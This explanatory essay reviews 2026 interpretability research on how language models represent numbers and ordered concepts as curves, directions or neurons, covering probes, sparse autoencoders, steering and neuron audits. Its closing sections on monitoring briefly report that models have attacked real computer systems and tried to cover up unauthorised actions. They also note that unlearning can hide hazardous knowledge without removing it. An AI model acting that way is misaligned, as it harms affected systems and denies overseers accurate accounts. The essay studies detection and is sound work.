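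The two components also interfere with each other. When the model reads only two neighbouring numbers, it is right 56% of the time if the larger comes first, as in 501 then 500, and 97% of the time if the smaller comes first. In the first case, attention at 500 has to favour the earlier 501 over 500 itself. The identity component makes this harder, because every number's identity matches itself best.

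### A good probe along the wrong direction

A linear probe predicts a number from its vector with an R² of 0.981, but the probe's direction has a cosine of only 0.216 with the order component, which the model uses for comparison. That is an angle of about 78 degrees. The probe can draw on anything in the vector that helps it predict the number, including the part that the model uses for naming. A cruder method, subtracting the average vector of the smaller half of the numbers from that of the larger half, gave a direction whose cosine with the order component was 0.99.

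Large models can also encode which of two numbers is larger but fail to use that information when they answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear probe at the end of the question was right more than 90% of the time in every model, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. They made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation.

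### One shape, or parts with separate jobs

Hindupur, Fel and Ba contrast two views of such curves. In the "crystal-like" view, the curve is one object, and any edit to the activations must preserve its shape. In their own "clay-like" view, different parts of the curve can serve different operations, so a researcher can change one part without preserving the whole.

The best evidence for the crystal-like view outside the Haiku study comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a curve through the average activation for each answer. Moving the activation along the curve from Tuesday to Friday shifted the model's probability through Wednesday and Thursday. Moving it in a straight line made the probability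 jump between days that aren't neighbours. They also searched for activations that would make the output change naturally, and these followed the same curve.

But the model had to name a specific day in these tests, while comparing two numbers requires only their order, which a straight direction can represent. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered at layer 28 of 32, long after Llama has done the addition in layer 18. Their results are therefore strong evidence about how the model turns a finished answer into words, but little evidence about how it reached the answer.

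An experiment on the small model's attention favours the clay-like view. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba made attention depend on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, the first component's share of the variance fell from 70% to 2.7%, and the numbers no longer lay in order along it. Changing the readout had no such effect. In this model, the order direction exists because of how the model compares numbers.

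Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, found something similar when they imposed a shape during training. Pulling a small language model's representations of numbers towards a helix raised its accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. In other experiments, the helix made multiplication worse, which fits the idea that a shape is useful only for certain operations. But the helix helped with addition only when it was complete and regular, so the whole shape does seem to matter for that task.

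Right angles between the directions for different properties are weaker support. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that Qwen2.5-Math separates odd from even numbers along a direction 88.8 degrees from the one for size. But they used the numbers 1 to 9, in which odd and even numbers both average 5, so one would expect the two directions to be nearly perpendicular whether or not the model uses them for different purposes.

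In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested whether Haiku's method extends to other ordered quantities. In Qwen3-4B, the components that transform the curve for indentation largely kept its values in order, but those that transform the curve for number size did not. This makes it less likely that models compare sizes by sliding one curve along another, though Hindupur and colleagues traced a different model.

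The small model shows that training can divide a curve into parts with separate functions, but it doesn't show that this generally happens in language models. Qwen's mistakes hint that it happens in Qwen. Hindupur and colleagues took activations from the pair (71, 89) and patched them into (71, 52) at the second number's last digit. Qwen answered 52 when they patched only v₂, and 59 when they patched the whole activation, combining the 5 from 52 with the 9 from 89. The direction v₂ apparently carried the number's size, while the rest of the activation carried its last digit. The reverse patch, which replaces everything at that position except v₂, would be a fuller test.

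## Reading a model by directions, curves or neurons

When Qwen compares two numbers, its neurons read straight directions through a curve. Someone who wants to read the model could therefore study the directions, the curve or the neurons. Most existing tools look for directions. In 2026, researchers argued for studying curves and then, partly at the same company, for studying single neurons.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

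Directions are easy to use, and they often work. A linear probe needs some labelled examples for training and then one dot product per reading. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero and none negative, then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum to match the original activation while keeping few features active. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Gurnee and colleagues doubted that they would have found Haiku's counting curves without such features.

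The main objection is that many concepts lie on curves rather than along single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how a sparse autoencoder represents such curves. If the autoencoder reproduces the activations accurately, its feature strengths taken together must still contain the curve, but someone who looks at one feature at a time may not be able to see it.

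Suppose the months lie on a flat circle, with April at 120°, August at 240° and December at 360°. Because an autoencoder's feature strengths can't be negative, covering the circle takes at least three feature directions, such as those of these three months. September, at 270°, is then 1.15 times the August feature plus 0.58 times the December feature. Each of the other months is also a mixture of at most two features. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small group of features represents a whole curve in this way. The autoencoder could instead have twelve features, one for each month, which they call shattering. Or it could have more features that overlap, some broad and some narrow, which they call dilution.

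They prove that an idealised autoencoder captures a curve under certain conditions, one of which is that its features are close enough to perpendicular. This condition is strict, since for a curve that takes up six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, every pair of features in the dictionary must have a cosine below 1/11. They also trained autoencoders with 512 features on mixtures of known shapes, such as spheres and doughnuts, in a 128-dimensional space. These autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

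Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution in the activations of real networks. For example, temperatures lie along a curve in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Both labels seem accurate, but neither shows that the two features belong to one scale.

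Dilution and shattering may explain why steering with a single feature often fails. In the example with three features, we could try to turn December into August by adding the August feature. Adding one unit gives October. Adding two units gives a point in the direction of September, but 1.73 times as far from the centre as any real month. However much we add, we never quite reach August, because the December feature is still on.

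Bhalla and colleagues also use the geometry to explain why autoencoders often learn different features when trained from different random seeds. Features that point at January, May and September would cover the same circle just as well.

If single features show only pieces of a curve, researchers can try to reassemble it by grouping the features. Bhalla and colleagues group them by how often they are active together, counting pairs that are rarely active together as well as pairs that often are. Grouping features by similar direction is unreliable, because if a circle of months were split across features, those for April and October would point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues' method recovered all the known shapes in the artificial data and found new curves in Llama, but they still consider it a stopgap because many real features respond to a mixture of things.

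### Steering along a curve or in a straight line

The best evidence for treating a curve as the unit of analysis comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered Llama from one answer to another both along a fitted curve and in a straight line. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, this curve is also a loop, because when Llama answers "Friday" it gives much of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

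They then replaced the activation with each of 50 points along each route and measured how far the outputs were from the curve of natural outputs. The first two columns of numbers show the total distance for each route, where lower is better. The other two show how well distances between activations correlate with distances between outputs.

| Task | Straying, along the curve | Straying, in a straight line | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, in a straight line |
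|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When the researchers steered in a straight line, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on average. Halfway along the line, words outside the category (weekdays, months, letters or ages) sometimes became more likely than any single word in it.

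A straight line between the activations for two weekdays can skip the days in between. Suppose a weekday's activation has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours, 0.1 with days two steps away and 0 with days three steps away. The midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday is the average of the two activations, so its similarity to any day is the average of that day's similarities to Tuesday and Friday. This is 0.5 for Tuesday and Friday, but only 0.25 for Wednesday and Thursday. If the days lay on a perfectly flat circle, Wednesday and Thursday would have the highest scores at the midpoint, but these would be only a fifth of a day's similarity with itself, so other words could easily score higher.

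But both routes start and end at the same two points, so a straight line also works for replacing Tuesday with Friday. The curve matters for partial changes, such as slightly raising a model's estimate of an age.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk over it, from which it could learn which words were neighbours. The activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions horizontally across the grid but hardly at all vertically. Unlike the order of the weekdays, this layout existed only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it from the statistics of its training text.

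In all the language tasks, the values on the curve are also the possible answers, and the researchers knew in advance how the values were arranged. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown what the curve would be for behaviors such as refusing a request or flattering a user, and that they steered only outputs, not the intermediate quantities the model computes. A whole curve may be the wrong unit for those quantities. Qwen compares numbers along straight directions, and in the small model that finds a maximum, order and identity are separate components with different functions.

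*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a method that requires somewhat less knowledge in advance. An ordinary linear probe for dates predicts the year itself. Modell's probe also finds other functions of the year that can be read linearly, and the method builds the curve from them. In Llama 2-7b, the activations for 29,503 songs, films and books roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Pushing the residual stream along the resulting curve changed the release years that Llama gave. But the probe still needs thousands of examples with known dates, so it can't find a curve for a concept that nobody can measure.

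### Training a model towards a shape

If networks compute with a shape, giving them the shape should help them learn. Hong and colleagues trained a model with 53 million parameters on web text, with addition problems making up 2% of the tokens. For part of the training, they added a penalty that grew with the difference between two tables of similarities, one for the model's activations for the numbers 0 to 999 and one for points on a helix. Accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over training, rose from 18% to 70%. There was no gain when they assigned the numbers to the helix in random order, so the gain depended on where each number was placed.

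The result shows that a network can learn to use a helix, and that it learns to add sooner when it has one. But a network trained in the ordinary way may not use a helix, and something other than the helix itself may have sped up the learning.

Other results from Hong and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the model needed information about place value and a helix is one way to supply it. Their tokenizer gives every number up to 999 its own token, so the model has to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. When they split the numbers into digits instead, the model learned about as fast as with the best of their shapes, and adding the helix then made little difference. A separate circle for each digit also worked almost as well as the helix (84.9% against 88.2%, in a version with more arithmetic).

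The researchers tested more directly whether models use the helix by leaving some three-digit numbers out of every arithmetic problem in training. Without the helix, the model correctly added the left-out numbers between 700 and 999 at most about 11% of the time. With a helix imposed on the number embeddings throughout training, it did so 99% of the time. When the researchers then gave one of these numbers the coordinates of another, the model answered 94% to 99% of the problems as if it were the other number, in seven of eight training runs. This works like a patching experiment and is good evidence that these models read the number from the helix, but the helix was imposed on them rather than learned.

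The evidence about ordinary models is mixed. In OLMo-2, an open language model, replacing a number's helix coordinates with those of a wrong number destroyed accuracy, so the model reads numbers from that part of its activations. But moving the coordinates onto a perfect helix never improved accuracy.

Todd and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. On questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months, the original model was right 36.3% of the time. They then trained it to place the starting month and the offset more exactly on the number circles at layer 18, without giving it the right answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% they got by training on the answers.

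They then copied the cleaner circles from the trained model into the original one, which raised accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training towards a shape had evidently changed other things too, and these mattered more than the cleaner circles. This may be because Llama makes many of its mistakes after the addition. An improvement after such training therefore doesn't show that the model's circles were the problem.

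### The return to neurons

Neurons have an advantage over directions in the residual stream because they are parts of the network rather than a choice of coordinates. The nonlinear function in each feed-forward layer acts on one neuron at a time, so we can't rotate the neurons into one another without changing what the network computes. Researchers largely gave up on neurons because a single one often responds to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which would mean that researchers have to untangle the neurons first, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

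Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit that first made superposition look plausible, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing a car feature there. In the same image model, InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

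Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many jobs that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

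These percentages come from preliminary audits in an informal essay. Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. It is also easy to find a common thread after the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a more exacting test on the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time.

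That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text rarely has anything to do with, say, Colorado. A harder test was to predict from the description how strongly a neuron would respond to each token. For strong activations, replacing the real values with the predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text, which is hard to do from a description that is merely plausible.

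*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

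By this measure, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron may still have more than one meaning, because a gated neuron can sometimes add its output vector and sometimes the negative of that vector, and the two may stand for different things.

The result also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool that turns output vectors into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages such tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average.

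Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### Why clean neurons can still write circles

This challenges the idea that researchers must look for structure in directions unrelated to single neurons. If a neuron mostly adds one concept, its output vector is already a meaningful direction, and researchers can read it from the weights without training an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features.

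Concepts can still overlap in the residual stream. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons, but its stream has room for far fewer directions at right angles to one another. Clean neurons are therefore evidence against the view that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but not against superposition in the stream.

Clean neurons are also compatible with circles, as the 28 addition neurons in Llama show. Suppose two neurons are equally active, one for sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and one for sums that leave a remainder of 3. A list of neuron descriptions would give "2 or 3", and the circle shows that their combined output points exactly halfway between the two. Tigges and colleagues cite the Llama study among the work they build on, and three of them, Kowal, Lewis and McGrath, also worked with Wurgaft on steering along curves.

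The neurons in such a group divide up a circle much as the features of a shattered autoencoder do. But the network itself uses the neurons, while researchers train the features afterwards, and another training run might divide the circle at different points.

A reader who looks only at neurons will miss a lot, though. When Haiku compares the length of a line with its width, attention heads rotate one curve onto another, and no neuron takes part in that step. Neurons may also be a poor unit of analysis in some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components were easier to understand than neurons and gave a more complete account of what the network does. Cammarata's experience with InceptionV1 suggests that AlexNet's old architecture could be the reason, but this guess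 is untested.

### Detecting, steering and explaining

The best unit for reading a model depends on the purpose. A monitor that flags harmful text only needs to detect a property, so it can use any direction that carries the information, even one that later layers don't use. For example, in the small model that finds a maximum, the probe for numbers would work well for detection but poorly for steering, because the model compares numbers along a different direction.

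Single neurons do reasonably well as detectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons generally picked out harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If labels are available, a direction trained on them is probably the better choice.

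A probe is risky if it reads something the model doesn't use. In the calendar network with two copies of the month, a probe on the spare copy would still read "April" after the working copy had changed to October. Such a probe can be right on every test and then fail when the two copies differ. Detection may not require that what the probe reads affects the model's output, but a probe that meets this condition is safer to rely on in new situations.

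Steering requires changing something that causally affects the model's output, but it needn't be what the model normally uses. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained steering vectors did. Function vectors can also steer models, even when scaled to many times the natural length. The results from Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that following the curve is better for a partial change to something like an age.

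However, a change in behaviour can mislead us about what has changed inside the model. Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the model to stop giving certain answers in ordinary use, but finding out whether somebody could bring the knowledge back requires understanding how the method works.

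To explain a model or predict what it will do in new conditions, we need to know what operation it performs. Knowing that Llama adds ordinary numbers first and then converts the result gives us reason to expect more mistakes when a sum runs past December. We would not expect this from the circle of months alone. No single unit of analysis is enough here, because the circles show how Llama represents the numbers, attention carries them to the end of the question, and the neurons combine them.

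Explanations of this kind take a lot of work, and a research team may decide that other work matters more. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now prioritises research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It wants to catch misalignment that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

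This is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to know why.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this change. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and Joshua Engels, who led the work on the circles of months and weekdays, helped write it.

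A monitor only has to detect its target, so Anthropic can build one without settling whether directions, curves or neurons are the right unit. One of Anthropic's methods uses none of these units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

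Finding the cause of an incident is harder. If the second model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must preserve much of the activation's information, but that doesn't show which part led the original model to act as it did. To find out, investigators would have to change the activation and see whether the original model still tries to hide what it did.
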